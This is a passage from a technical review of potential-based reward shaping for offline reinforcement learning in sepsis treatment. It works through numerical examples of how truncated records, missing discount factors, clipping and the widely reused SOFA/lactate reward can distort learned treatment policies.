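Suppose learner A gets the shaping reward as well as the base reward and starts with every Q-value at 0. Learner B gets only the base reward and starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s). Both train on the same record, in which the patient receives "mask" and then has an outcome of 5, and both move their Q-values halfway towards each new target.

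| | Learner A (shaped) | Learner B (starts at Φ) |
|---|---|---|
| Target for masking in Unstable | 8.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 8.1 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| New Q-value | from 0 to 4.05 | from 0 to 4.05 |
| Target in Masked | 5 − 9 = −4 | 5 |
| New Q-value | from 0 to −2 | from 9 to 7 |

The two learners' Q-values differ by exactly Φ(s) in each state, 0 in Unstable and 9 in Masked, however many records they process. The learners also choose the same actions, provided the choice depends only on differences between Q-values, as it does when each learner picks the action with the highest Q-value.

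So Φ works like an initial estimate of each state's value, which the learner then corrects using the data. After this one record, both learners overrate masking because of the designer's mistake. Bahrpeyma warns that Wiewiora's equivalence covers learners that store a separate value for each state and action, and does not automatically extend to neural networks.

### Potentials that depend on the action or on time

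A clinician may want to give advice about treatments rather than states, such as "prefer vasopressors here". Wiewiora and colleagues extended potentials to actions in 2003, with the form

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

The sum still telescopes, but now it leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. As Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, the learner must therefore add the potential back before it chooses, picking the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q is the shaped value.

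The correction is necessary because, without it, even good advice can lead to the wrong treatment. Suppose the designer in the example rightly favours treatment and sets Φ to 6 for treating in Unstable and 0 for masking. The shaped values are then 9 − 6 = 3 for treating and 4.5 − 0 = 4.5 for masking, so a learner that picks the higher shaped value chooses masking. Adding Φ back restores the original values of 9 and 4.5, and the learner chooses treating.

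Potentials can also change during training, for example because the model that produces them improves. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the shaping term uses each potential as it stood when the learner was in that state:

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times of arrival in s and s′. The return changes by −Φ(s₀, t₀) and the Q-value by −Φ(s, t), neither of which depends on the action. The potential does not even have to settle down, and their experiments include random potentials that never do. The equivalence with starting values no longer holds, because a starting value cannot reflect later changes in Φ.

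Breaking the timing condition can change which action is best. Suppose Masked has a potential of 9 when the patient arrives, and an update lowers it to 3 before the patient leaves. If the shaping reward adds 0.9 × 9 on arrival but subtracts only 3 on leaving, masking is worth 8.1 + 0.9 × (5 − 3) = 9.9, more than treating. This can happen when an algorithm stores old steps and recomputes only part of their reward. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this from recomputing both potentials from the same current Φ. Recomputing both gives ordinary shaping at each moment, although the learning problem then changes each time Φ does.

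Φ can depend on anything in the state. Bahrpeyma describes 2025 work by Lidayan and colleagues that defines the potential on the whole history, with the shaping term γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁), where hₜ is the history up to step t. This suits hospital data, where researchers often already condense a patient's history into the state. But if the potential uses information that the state leaves out, the guarantee applies to a larger decision process that includes this information, and not necessarily to the original one.

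### Making an arbitrary bonus safe

Most advice is not written as a potential. A designer may have a bonus for particular actions or events and want to keep it without changing the best policy. Researchers have tried several ways to convert such a bonus into a potential-based form, and one well-known attempt failed.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, let the algorithm learn a suitable potential while it trains. It keeps a second set of values, Φ(s, a), and moves each one towards

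−B(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′),

where B is the desired bonus. Once these values settle, Φ(s, a) equals this target on average, so the shaping term γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) averages out to B. The learner therefore receives the bonus the designer wanted, in what looks like a safe form. The original paper claimed that no correction was necessary if Φ started at zero.

Behboudian and colleagues found the mistake in the proof. Because Φ depends on the action, the learner has to add back its current value, not its starting value of zero. Without this correction, the learner maximises the base reward plus an ordinary bonus, which is the situation that led to masking in the table. The original experiments had not revealed the problem because they used only good advice. In one of them, the agent had to cross a 20 by 20 grid to the bottom right corner and earned a bonus for moving right or down. When Behboudian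 and colleagues ran experiments with the correction, good advice no longer sped up learning, which had been the purpose of the method.

Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping, gradually removes the advice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the weight on the shaping starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode until it reaches zero, where the designer chooses C. Training then continues on the base reward alone. This is safe as long as enough training remains for the learner to correct any bad behavior it learned from the shaping.

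Other methods come from work on *intrinsic rewards*, which encourage an agent to explore, usually by paying it for reaching unfamiliar states. Offline learners cannot explore, so these rewards have little direct use with hospital records, but the conversion methods work for other bonuses too. Generalized Reward Matching pays a bonus when the agent earns it and takes it back later:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ γ^(i−t) m(t, i) Fᵢ, summed over i from 0 to t.

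Here Fᵢ is the original bonus at step i, and m(t, i) is the fraction of it that the algorithm subtracts at step t. The method preserves the optimal policies of an episodic task if no bonus depends on later actions and the algorithm subtracts each bonus in full by the end of the episode, but never before adding it. An earlier method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation, is the special case in which the algorithm subtracts all the bonuses at the last step.

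This repairs the plain bonus in the treat-or-mask example. Masking earns 9 at once, and the algorithm takes back 9 / 0.9 = 10 at the next step, so its value is 9 + 0.9 × (5 − 10) = 4.5. The same calculation for treating gives 9. The drawback is that in a long episode, the algorithm may not take back the bonus until much later. Forbes and colleagues tested matching, potential-based motivation and fading on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which real rewards are extremely rare, and none of the three did better than the uncorrected exploration bonus.

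Their own method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping, changes a bonus only when it would alter the decision. For an action that is worse than the best under the base reward, it adds this correction to the bonus F:

min(0, V − Q + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F − ε).

V is the base value of the state under the best policy, Q is the base value of the action, and V_I is the largest total bonus available to a policy that is optimal for the base reward. ε is a very small positive number. For masking in the example, V is 9, Q is 4.5, V_I is 3, V_I(s′) is 0 and F is 9, so the correction is −1.5 − ε. With this correction, masking scores just under 12 and treating scores exactly 12, and the learner still gets most of the bonus. If several actions are best, a matching rule keeps them tied.

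The corrected bonus depends on the action in a way that no potential of the usual kind can reproduce, yet it preserves the optimal policy. This does not contradict the necessity half of the theorem, because the correction uses V and Q, which are specific to the problem. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate them. That may be reasonable in a video game, where the agent can keep testing its estimates, and the corrected bonus did better than the uncorrected one in *Montezuma's Revenge*. It looks much less attractive with hospital records, because if the algorithm already overestimates the value of an untried dose, the correction will preserve the wrong choice.

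### Where the numbers come from

Any Φ leaves the best policy unchanged, so the choice depends on which one helps learning most. Ng and colleagues suggested V*(s), the value of the state under the best policy. In the example, this is 9 for Unstable, 10 for Stable and 5 for Masked. The shaping term is then 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for treating and 0.9 × 5 − 9 = −4.5 for masking. The first step now shows which treatment is better and by how much, so the learner doesn't have to wait for the outcome. This would solve the credit assignment problem, but anyone who knew V* would already know how to treat the patient.

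A rough estimate of each state's value is a more realistic potential. Klassen describes a grid experiment by Ng and colleagues in which each step gives a reward of -1 and moves succeed 80% of the time. They estimated a square's value as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, and tried both this estimate and half of it as potentials. In a harder version, where the agent had to collect flags in order, the estimate also depended on how many flags the agent had collected.

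For hospital patients, Riachi and colleagues suggest basing Φ on an estimate of the risk of death. Suppose the base reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, with no discounting. Φ can then be set to the expected reward, which is 100 − 200p for a patient whose risk of death is p. If the risk falls from 30% to 20%, Φ rises from 40 to 60 and the learner receives a shaping reward of 20. A model trained on old records predicts outcomes under the clinicians' treatment rather than the best policy, but the theorem holds even if Φ is inaccurate.

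Newer work tries to produce potentials automatically. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, compute them from past records in which hidden factors may have influenced the actions. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) takes them from a language model, Qwen-2.5, but its pilot ran without the shaping, so it did not test whether these potentials help. It also warns that a bad Φ can slow learning arbitrarily even though the best policy stays the same. With a fixed set of records, the learner cannot collect more data to make up for this.

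### A wrong base reward stays wrong

The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy under the base reward. If the base reward poorly reflects what patients need, that policy can still be bad for them. Suppose the designer counts only deaths in intensive care. Many masked patients leave the unit alive and die later, so Masked now scores 11 instead of 5, while Stable still scores 10. Masking is worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 and treating is worth 9, so the best policy under this reward is to mask.

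Even an excellent Φ cannot fix this. Suppose a clinician knows the long-term prognosis and sets the potentials to 10 for Stable and 5 for Masked. Masking then scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × (11 − 5) = 9.9, as before. The potential for Masked cancels out, so the clinician's correct knowledge has no more effect than the designer's earlier mistake did.

Any other preference a designer expresses through Φ, such as fewer days on a ventilator or less organ damage, may likewise change how fast the algorithm learns but cannot change which policy is best. If a preference should change which policy is best, it belongs in the base reward, with an explicit weight that others can question.

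A reward without the potential form is not necessarily worse for patients. A penalty for organ failure, for example, might make up for a base reward that ignores disability among survivors. But the penalty then becomes part of the goal, and its designers have to defend it as such rather than present it as a harmless aid to learning.

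## Where the guarantee fails in hospital data and deep learning

Shaping terms can fail to cancel when a team cuts records short, leaves out the discount factor, clips the rewards or measures the patient's state after treatment has begun. All of these can happen in routine data preparation. Learning from fixed records also removes the main benefit of shaping, which is to guide exploration. A bad potential can still distort what a neural network learns when training time is limited.

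### Records that stop too early

Over a hospital stay, the discounted shaping terms sum to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Treatment affects the last state, so the potential there must be zero for the guarantee to hold. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where it is not. An agent chooses between two final states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. The shaped scores are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

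Sepsis records usually stop at a fixed time rather than at an outcome. The cutoff is, for example, 48 hours after onset in *Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) and 52 hours in the work of Sun and Tang. A patient may be recovering or close to death at that point. If the software computes Φ from the final row of measurements as it does for every other row, the record ends with a potential that no later step subtracts.

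Suppose the record in the treat-or-mask example stops one step early, in Stable or Masked, and the team attaches the known outcome there. The base reward still favours treating, by 10 to 5. With shaping, the scores are

treat: 10 + 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 12.7

mask: 5 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 13.1.

Masking now scores higher because the step that would have subtracted its potential of 9 is missing. Every shaping term in this record has the correct form, so checking only the formula would not reveal the problem.

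The damage depends on how wrong Φ is at the cut. If the last potential equals the patient's expected outcome, the leftover term adds a second, slightly discounted copy of what the base reward already measures. With potentials of 10 and 5, for example, the scores would be 19 and 9.5, and treating would still score higher. A potential based on a good model of the risk of death might come fairly close to that expected outcome. One based on organ failure scores probably would not, and it would leave a bonus for a low score at hour 48 whatever happened to the patient afterwards.

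Grześ fixes this by setting Φ to zero at the state where each record stops. The same state can keep its usual potential when it appears in the middle of another record. The last shaping term is then −Φ(s), and the scores in the shortened example go back to 10 and 5. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* applies the same rule to training episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps.

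Two simpler repairs are less reliable. One is to leave out the last shaping term, which Grześ suggested in earlier work and later rejected. In the full-length example, this has the same effect as rewarding only improvements, so masking gets the highest return. The other is to give every final state the same non-zero potential C. This is safe if γ is 1 or all records have the same length. Otherwise, the leftover term γ^T C is larger in magnitude for shorter records, so a positive C rewards a policy for ending the record early, even through death.

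### A missing discount factor

A natural way to reward improvement is to pay the plain change in the potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If γ is below 1, this differs from potential-based shaping:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is harmless. The rest is a bonus that the learner receives at every step and that later steps don't cancel. With γ = 0.99, it adds 0.4 per step in a state with a potential of 40 and subtracts 0.4 per step in a state with a potential of −40. It therefore rewards longer episodes when Φ is positive and penalizes them when Φ is negative, compared with a potential of zero at the end.

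This matters most when treatment affects how long the record lasts. If the record ends when a patient comes off the ventilator, a positive potential rewards the policy for waiting and a negative one rewards it for finishing sooner, whether or not the patient is ready.

The residue can also distort comparisons between records of equal length. Suppose the base reward is ±100 and the potential is the earlier one based on the risk of death, 100 − 200p. Two policies have the same true survival over 18 steps, but after the first state one keeps the predicted risk at 30% and the other at 40%. The potentials are 40 and 20, so the first policy gains 0.2 more per step, or about 3.1 over the stay after discounting. A one-percentage-point fall in mortality adds only about 1.7 to the return. The missing γ could therefore outweigh a real mortality difference of 1.5 percentage points, which is large compared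 with the likely effect of any single decision.

In the treat-or-mask example, the error is too small to change the choice: treating scores 3 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 9.3, and masking scores 9 + 0.9 × (5 − 9) = 5.4. But the error grows as the discount factor falls. With the γ of 0.7 used in one sepsis experiment, it would be 30% of the potential at every step.

Shaping with the plain difference in potential preserves the best policy if the learner does not discount. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim use it for this reason in their work on confounded records, with undiscounted returns and a final potential of zero. Grześ notes that with discounting, the plain difference preserves the best policy only if the designer fits the shaping reward to the problem's transition probabilities, which hospital researchers do not know.

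The same fault can appear later, when a team tunes its algorithm. If the team computes and saves shaped rewards with a discount factor γ₁ and then trains with γ₂, each step's reward contains an extra (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′). It is safer to save the base reward and the potential separately and combine them during training.

### Clipping, rescaling and shifting rewards

Clipping a reward, which means cutting off values beyond some limit, is not among the changes that Ng and colleagues proved safe.

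Suppose a patient's potential rises from 0 to 9 in three steps of 3, then falls back to 0 in one step. With γ = 1, the shaping terms are 3, 3, 3 and −9, which sum to 0. If the software clips each term to between −3 and 3, the last becomes −3 and the total becomes 6. Clipping would therefore favour treatments that slowly improve the measurements before a sudden collapse, and penalise those that produce a sudden improvement followed by a slow decline, even though the patient ends up where they started in both cases. Smooth functions that flatten large changes, such as the hyperbolic tangent in one well-known lactate reward, have a similar effect.

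Designers who worry about extreme values can clip the potential instead. A clipped Φ is still a function of the state, so its discounted differences still cancel. Applying a hyperbolic tangent to the potential also preserves this cancellation, as long as the software applies it before taking the difference.

Unlike multiplying rewards by a positive constant, adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when records differ in length, although it is safe if the process never ends. Software may do this when it standardises rewards by subtracting their average. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains that adding c at each step is equivalent to using the constant potential c/(γ − 1). With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, that potential is −100. To return it to zero, the final step would need a shaping reward of 100 instead of 1. Without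 this correction, every extra step in the record adds a reward of 1.

### Measurements taken after the dose

A four-hour average can mix the patient's condition before a treatment with the effects of that treatment. If the state and the dose come from the same four hours, the state used to choose the dose already includes some of the dose's effects.

Suppose two patients each start with a mean blood pressure of 55. One receives a vasopressor, and the pressure stays at 55 for an hour and then at 75 for three hours, an average of 70. The other receives fluids, and the hourly readings are 55, 57, 59 and 61, an average of 58. Both have a pressure of 72 throughout the next four hours. In this example, Φ is one tenth of the average pressure over each four-hour period, and γ is 1.

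| | Recorded state | Next state | Shaping reward | Reward from the starting pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | 70 | 72 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Fluids | 58 | 72 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The vasopressor gets less credit when it works faster, because part of its effect then appears in Φ(s), which the formula subtracts. If there was an earlier step, the decision made there gets that credit instead, since its next state includes the higher pressure.

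The sum still telescopes, but the leftover −Φ(s₀) now depends on the first treatment. In effect, Φ now depends on the action but lacks the correction that action-dependent potentials need. The theorem still holds for a decision process that treats the four-hour average as known in advance, but clinicians don't face that process because the average doesn't exist until the four hours are over.

Sun and Tang avoid this by pairing each state with the treatment given in the next step. This causes a milder problem, because the next state then covers the same hours as the treatment. If a patient's blood pressure falls early in those hours and the clinician responds with a vasopressor, the next state's average pressure includes the fall that prompted the dose. The shaping term may therefore make the vasopressor look harmful at first. Potential-based shaping cancels this error in the following step,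 but a plain bonus would not.

Shorter time steps reduce both problems. According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), they put the state closer to the moment of decision, which makes it easier to account for the clinicians' reasons. But they can also make the learned policy unstable when data is limited, so the study treats both one-hour and four-hour steps as defensible.

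Evaluation on the same records is not conclusive. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) concludes from a simulated trial that forcing irregular decisions into a fixed schedule can produce policies that adapt poorly when the timing varies. Standard retrospective evaluation missed this weakness when it used records processed in the same way. According to the paper, falsely optimistic results could lead researchers to start a clinical trial too soon.

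### What shaping can still do with fixed records

In a simulator, early rewards for approaching a goal lead an agent to visit useful states sooner. An offline learner cannot benefit in this way because clinicians have already chosen all the actions in its data.

Wiewiora showed that shaping is equivalent to changing the starting Q-values, provided both learners receive the same sequence of experiences. Online, the learners must also choose the same actions for this to hold, but offline they only need to process the same records in the same order. With suitable step sizes, the starting values eventually stop affecting Q-learning's estimates for any action that appears often enough, so exact training to convergence gives the same choice among recorded treatments with or without shaping.

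Shaping can make the learner prefer an unrecorded treatment, because the learner never updates that treatment's value. Suppose the Masked state has a second possible dose that no clinician gave. Without shaping, the recorded dose would reach a value of 5 and the untried dose would stay at its starting value of 0, so the learner would choose the recorded dose. With shaping, the recorded dose has a value of 5 − 9 = −4 and the untried dose stays at 0, so the learner prefers the untried dose, as if it were worth 9. Masking in the Unstable state then scores 8.1 instead of 4.5. That is still less than the 9 for treating, but if the designer had set the potential of Masked to 11, masking would score 9.9.

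A simple offline learner becomes optimistic about untried doses when the potential is high and cautious when it is low. Even two potentials that rank patients identically can have these opposite effects. For a patient with a SOFA score of 8, the potential −SOFA gives an untried dose a starting value of −8 in terms of the base reward, whereas 24 − SOFA gives it 16. Batch-constrained Q-learning largely avoids the problem by excluding rare actions.

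Shaping could still bring in outside knowledge, such as a risk model from another hospital. But if Φ is estimated from the training records, it adds no new outcome data and may repeat the records' biases. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim show this bias in a simulated walking robot whose demonstrators respond to something the learner does not observe. The true value of being stable is 5.5, against 5.0 for being unstable. Standard estimates from an incompetent demonstrator's records are −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, so a potential based on them would penalise the robot for becoming stable. Their method computes safer upper bounds on the values, but its proven benefit is for an agent that later explores online, which a hospital policy would not be allowed to do freely.

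### Pessimism and shaped values

It would be reasonable to worry that shaping interferes with pessimistic algorithms. For exact versions of conservative and implicit Q-learning, it does not.

*Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) writes the penalty in conservative Q-learning (CQL) as

α × { average of Q(s, a) over sampled actions − average of Q(s, a) over recorded actions }.

Both averages use the same recorded states, so replacing Q(s, a) with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) lowers each by the average of Φ and leaves their difference unchanged. Suppose two doses have values of 50 and 46, and clinicians always gave the second. Sampling both equally gives a penalty of 48 − 46 = 2. With a potential of 40, the values become 10 and 6, and the penalty is still 8 − 6 = 2.

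The rest of the CQL loss measures how far the Q-values are from satisfying the Bellman equation. This error is also unchanged:

[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) − Φ(s)) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Every solution to the original problem therefore has a counterpart in the shaped problem with the same loss and the same policy. Kumar and colleagues' lower bound on a policy's value also carries over, because shaping reduces both the estimate and the true value by the same potential.

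Implicit Q-learning (IQL) also has a separate state value V(s). *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) sets out its three losses, which fit V to Q, fit Q to r + γV(s′), and imitate recorded actions with the weight exp(β(Q − V)), where β controls how strongly the policy favours better actions. The first loss uses the lopsided average of Kostrikov and colleagues, which shifts by exactly Φ(s) if the values of all actions in the state shift by Φ(s). Shaping lowers both Q and V by Φ(s), so Q − V is unchanged. In the second loss, the potentials cancel as they do in CQL.

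Rescaling rewards doesn't change the best policy, but it does affect these algorithms. If every reward becomes k times larger, the squared error in CQL grows by a factor of k², while the penalty grows only by a factor of k. This reduces the effective penalty weight to α/k, so changing the final reward from ±1 to ±100 makes the same α a hundred times weaker. In IQL, the exponent β(Q − V) becomes k times larger, which moves the policy further from plain imitation. In benchmark tests, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that IQL's total return fell by 17.2% without reward normalisation.

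If the software divides all rewards by their range, adding a shaping term changes the divisor and therefore the degree of pessimism. Researchers comparing shaped and unshaped rewards might then see a different treatment policy and attribute the difference to the potential, when the change of scale caused it.

Other forms of pessimism depend on the absolute level of the values. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard method that, for original rewards between 0 and 1, limits estimated values to between 0 and the number of steps. A shaped value of −4 would become 0, which would break the equivalence. For sparse outcomes, the paper's own algorithm splits one final score into estimated rewards for each step and adds a penalty for uncertainty in those estimates. Exact potential-based shaping needs no such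 penalty because errors in Φ cancel, but it is less able to correct the original reward.

### Neural networks and early stopping

These equivalences assume that the learner can represent every value exactly and trains until those values stop changing, but clinical studies use neural networks, limited data and a finite number of updates. Under these conditions a good potential can help, because the network has to learn only the difference between Φ and the true value, while a bad potential leaves the network more to correct.

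The table shows this for the full-length treat-or-mask example. Each pass goes through one treated and one masked record from beginning to end, and moves each Q-value halfway towards its target. All values start at zero.

| Passes | Treat, unshaped | Mask, unshaped | Treat, shaped | Mask, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 3.60 | 5.18 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 2.25 | 5.51 | 5.29 |
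| 4 | 6.19 | 3.09 | 6.86 | 5.12 |
| Limit | 9 | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 |

Without shaping, the learner ranks treating above masking from the second pass. With shaping, it does so only from the third, so a team that stopped after two passes would get the worse policy. The error disappears quickly with only two actions, but a network trained on long stays has many more values to correct. Its parameters also affect several states at once, so an error in a common state can spread to rare ones that have little data to correct it.

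Even a sensible potential can give misleading rewards at individual steps. With γ = 0.99, a rise in potential from 60 to 60.5 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 60.5 − 60, or about −0.1, because the discount is larger than the improvement. Müller and Kudenko note that any continuous potential has this problem when the improvement is small enough. These misleading rewards make no difference once the learner has accounted for later steps, but early stopping may end training before then.

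The network's initial values also matter. In *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) studied the simplest case, adding the same constant to every reward. In a process that never ends, with γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises the true Q-values by 100. A network's estimates usually start near zero and may stay there for actions it has never seen, in which case it undervalues those actions by about 100. A positive shift therefore makes the learner cautious about unfamiliar actions, and a negative shift makes it optimistic about them.

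Experiments on simulated movement tasks tested constant reward shifts with batch-constrained Q-learning and conservative Q-learning (CQL), using 10 runs for each setting. Positive shifts improved performance and negative shifts worsened it. Algebraically, a constant shift should make no difference to CQL in a process that never ends, so the gain presumably came from imperfect training.

However, some of the improvement may have another explanation. Müller and Kudenko point out that Sun and colleagues' analysis omits the condition that the potential must be zero in terminal states. In a task such as hopping, where the episode ends if the robot falls, a positive shift also changes the goal by rewarding the robot for staying upright. The experiments still show that a supposedly neutral shift can affect an offline policy, but they do not show which constant would suit hospital data, and Sun and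 colleagues had no theory for choosing one.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Offline algorithms sometimes perform well even when the reward is completely wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on simulated robot tasks with five algorithms, including CQL and IQL. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several datasets the resulting policies did better than the behaviour policy that collected the data, and a few did better than policies trained on the true reward.

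Their explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. A pessimistic agent tries to stay in situations the records cover, even if the reward gives it no reason to. In one of their small examples, an agent has to reach a key without touching lava. A record ends early if the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. The longest records therefore come from successful attempts, so an agent that avoids leaving the data ends up at the key under all three wrong rewards.

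The effect was much weaker without this kind of bias. In a running task where all recorded attempts had the same length, agents trained on wrong rewards usually did no better than the policy that had produced the records. On datasets collected from a wide variety of policies, wrong rewards generally led to worse results than the true reward. IQL was fairly robust to wrong rewards, but CQL failed almost completely with them on one walking task.

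Li, Misra and colleagues mention healthcare as a field where the data may have a helpful bias, since qualified people choose the actions and intervene to prevent disasters. Sepsis records seem to be a mixed case. A death during the observation window shortens the record, so a pessimistic agent would learn to avoid death. But an early discharge may also shorten the record, and patients who die after the window have records as long as survivors' records. A fixed 48-hour cut-off probably makes the data more like the running task, where training with a wrong reward usually achieved, at best, something close to imitation.

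A flawed reward may go unnoticed when the policy mostly imitates competent clinicians. Suppose a team trains a strongly pessimistic policy with a reward that favours masking. If clinicians rarely masked, the policy will mostly recommend ordinary care and get a reasonable survival estimate, so the team may conclude that the reward is sound. The fault could appear later, when the team weakens the pessimism or adds records from hospitals with more varied practice, because either change gives the reward more influence over treatment.

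A useful control is to train the same algorithm with zero, random and reversed rewards. If the resulting policies score about as well as the one trained on the intended reward, there is little evidence that the intended reward is helping. Li, Misra and colleagues could measure each policy's true performance in a simulator, but hospital researchers would have to rely on off-policy evaluation, which may be too imprecise to tell the policies apart.

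Matching clinicians' records does not ensure that a treatment model is safe, either. In a 2026 conference abstract for the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), Hangqi Ren and Junyi Liao examined how treatment models respond when one measurement changes. One model, MedDT, lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, contrary to resuscitation guidelines. Ren and Liao argue that a good statistical fit can hide such unsafe behaviour, and they recommend directly checking how a model responds to these changes.

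## The SOFA and lactate rewards used for sepsis, term by term

Researchers have been reusing one shaped reward for sepsis since 2017, and it contains several of the faults described so far. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, wanted their algorithm to receive feedback whenever a patient's organ function or lactate changed. At every four-hour step except the last, the reward is

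r = −0.025 (if SOFA is unchanged and above zero) − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate).

The reward at the last step is +15 if the patient survived the ICU stay and −15 otherwise. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x), is close to x when x is near 0 and levels off at 1 or −1 when x is far from 0, so a single change in lactate can raise or lower the reward by at most 2.

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan et al., 2026) uses the same coefficients and ±15 terminal reward to train a language model that recommends sepsis treatment. *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera et al., 2025) keeps the three terms but lets clinicians set the weights.

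Raghu and colleagues chose small coefficients so that the intermediate rewards would not outweigh the final one. The final rewards for survival and death differ by 30 points, so before discounting, 0.3 points are equivalent to one percentage point in the probability of survival. Riachi and colleagues correctly observe that the reward as a whole is not potential-based, but the three terms depart from that form in different ways and by very different amounts.

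### The two SOFA terms

The reward term for a change in SOFA is nearly potential-based shaping. It is the undiscounted difference in the potential Φ = −0.125 × SOFA, so the rewards for a rise in SOFA and a later fall of the same size cancel, except for a small difference due to discounting.

The SOFA term's main fault is that nothing returns the final potential to zero, because the last step carries only the ±15 for survival or death. The SOFA changes therefore add up to 0.125 × (first score − last score). A policy that brings the score from 12 down to 2 receives 1.25 on top of any reward for survival, as much as it would get from raising the chance of survival by about 4 percentage points. Adding 0.125 × the last score to the final reward, for survivors and non-survivors alike, fixes this. The correction is larger for patients who end up sicker, but it brings the SOFA total to 0.125 × the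 first score, which no treatment can change.

The penalty for an unchanged score is not a difference in any potential. Without discounting, a potential difference is zero when nothing changes, but this term subtracts 0.025. A patient whose score stays at 8 for 16 steps therefore loses 0.40. If the score alternates between 8 and 9 instead, each rise subtracts 0.125 and each fall adds 0.125, so the total is zero and the less stable patient receives the higher reward. Raghu and colleagues wanted to penalise high scores as well as rising ones, and this term may have been meant to do that, but it subtracts the same amount for a steady score of 1 as for a steady score of 20. The effect is small, since 0.40 is equivalent to 1.3 percentage points of survival.

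### The lactate cycle

The lactate term is a much bigger problem. Suppose lactate jumps from 2 to 6 mmol/L in one step and then falls by 1 mmol/L in each of the next four. The jump lowers the total reward by 2 × tanh(4) = 2.00. Each fall adds 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52, so the four together add 6.09. Lactate is back at its starting level, but the total reward has risen by 4.09.

The gain from one lactate cycle equals the reward from raising survival by about 14 percentage points. In the 2017 cohort, 2,315 of the 17,898 patients (12.9%) died. Preventing all of those deaths would raise the average final reward by 3.9, slightly less than the gain from one cycle.

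The cap on large changes causes the problem, so the gain depends on the size of the jump. In each row of the table, lactate jumps once and then falls back to its starting level in four equal steps.

| Jump (mmol/L) | Cost of the jump | Earned by the falls | Net gain | Worth in survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.1 points |
| 2 | 1.93 | 3.70 | 1.77 | 5.9 points |
| 4 | 2.00 | 6.09 | 4.09 | 13.6 points |
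| 8 | 2.00 | 7.71 | 5.71 | 19.0 points |

Discounting does not necessarily shrink the distortion. If γ is 0.99 and lactate jumps from 2 to 6 at the start of an 18-step stay, the gain is worth nearly 16 percentage points, because the outcome reward comes later than the lactate rewards and is discounted more.

A policy is unlikely to learn to cause lactate spikes, since no dose reliably produces a sharp rise followed by a smooth recovery. It could more plausibly learn to favour slow recovery. Suppose two patients start with a lactate of 6 and both get down to 2. The reward totals 2.00 for the patient who improves in a single step and 6.09 for the one who takes four steps. The slower treatment therefore scores 4.09 points higher, although clinicians would normally welcome a quick fall in lactate.

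Raghu and colleagues introduced the cap because the largest lactate changes were far bigger than average. The cap limits the reward for each step but not the total, so a fall in lactate from 12 to 2 in ten equal steps adds up to 15.2 in lactate reward, about as much as the reward for surviving.

The total also depends on how often lactate is measured. Laboratory results arrive irregularly, and researchers commonly carry the last value forward until a new one appears, as Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. If lactate falls steadily from 6 to 2 over 16 hours, testing at every step gives a total reward of 6.09, while a single test at the end gives 2.00 for the same recovery. Because the actions are doses, not tests, an algorithm may credit the extra reward to whatever doses closely monitored patients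 tend to receive.

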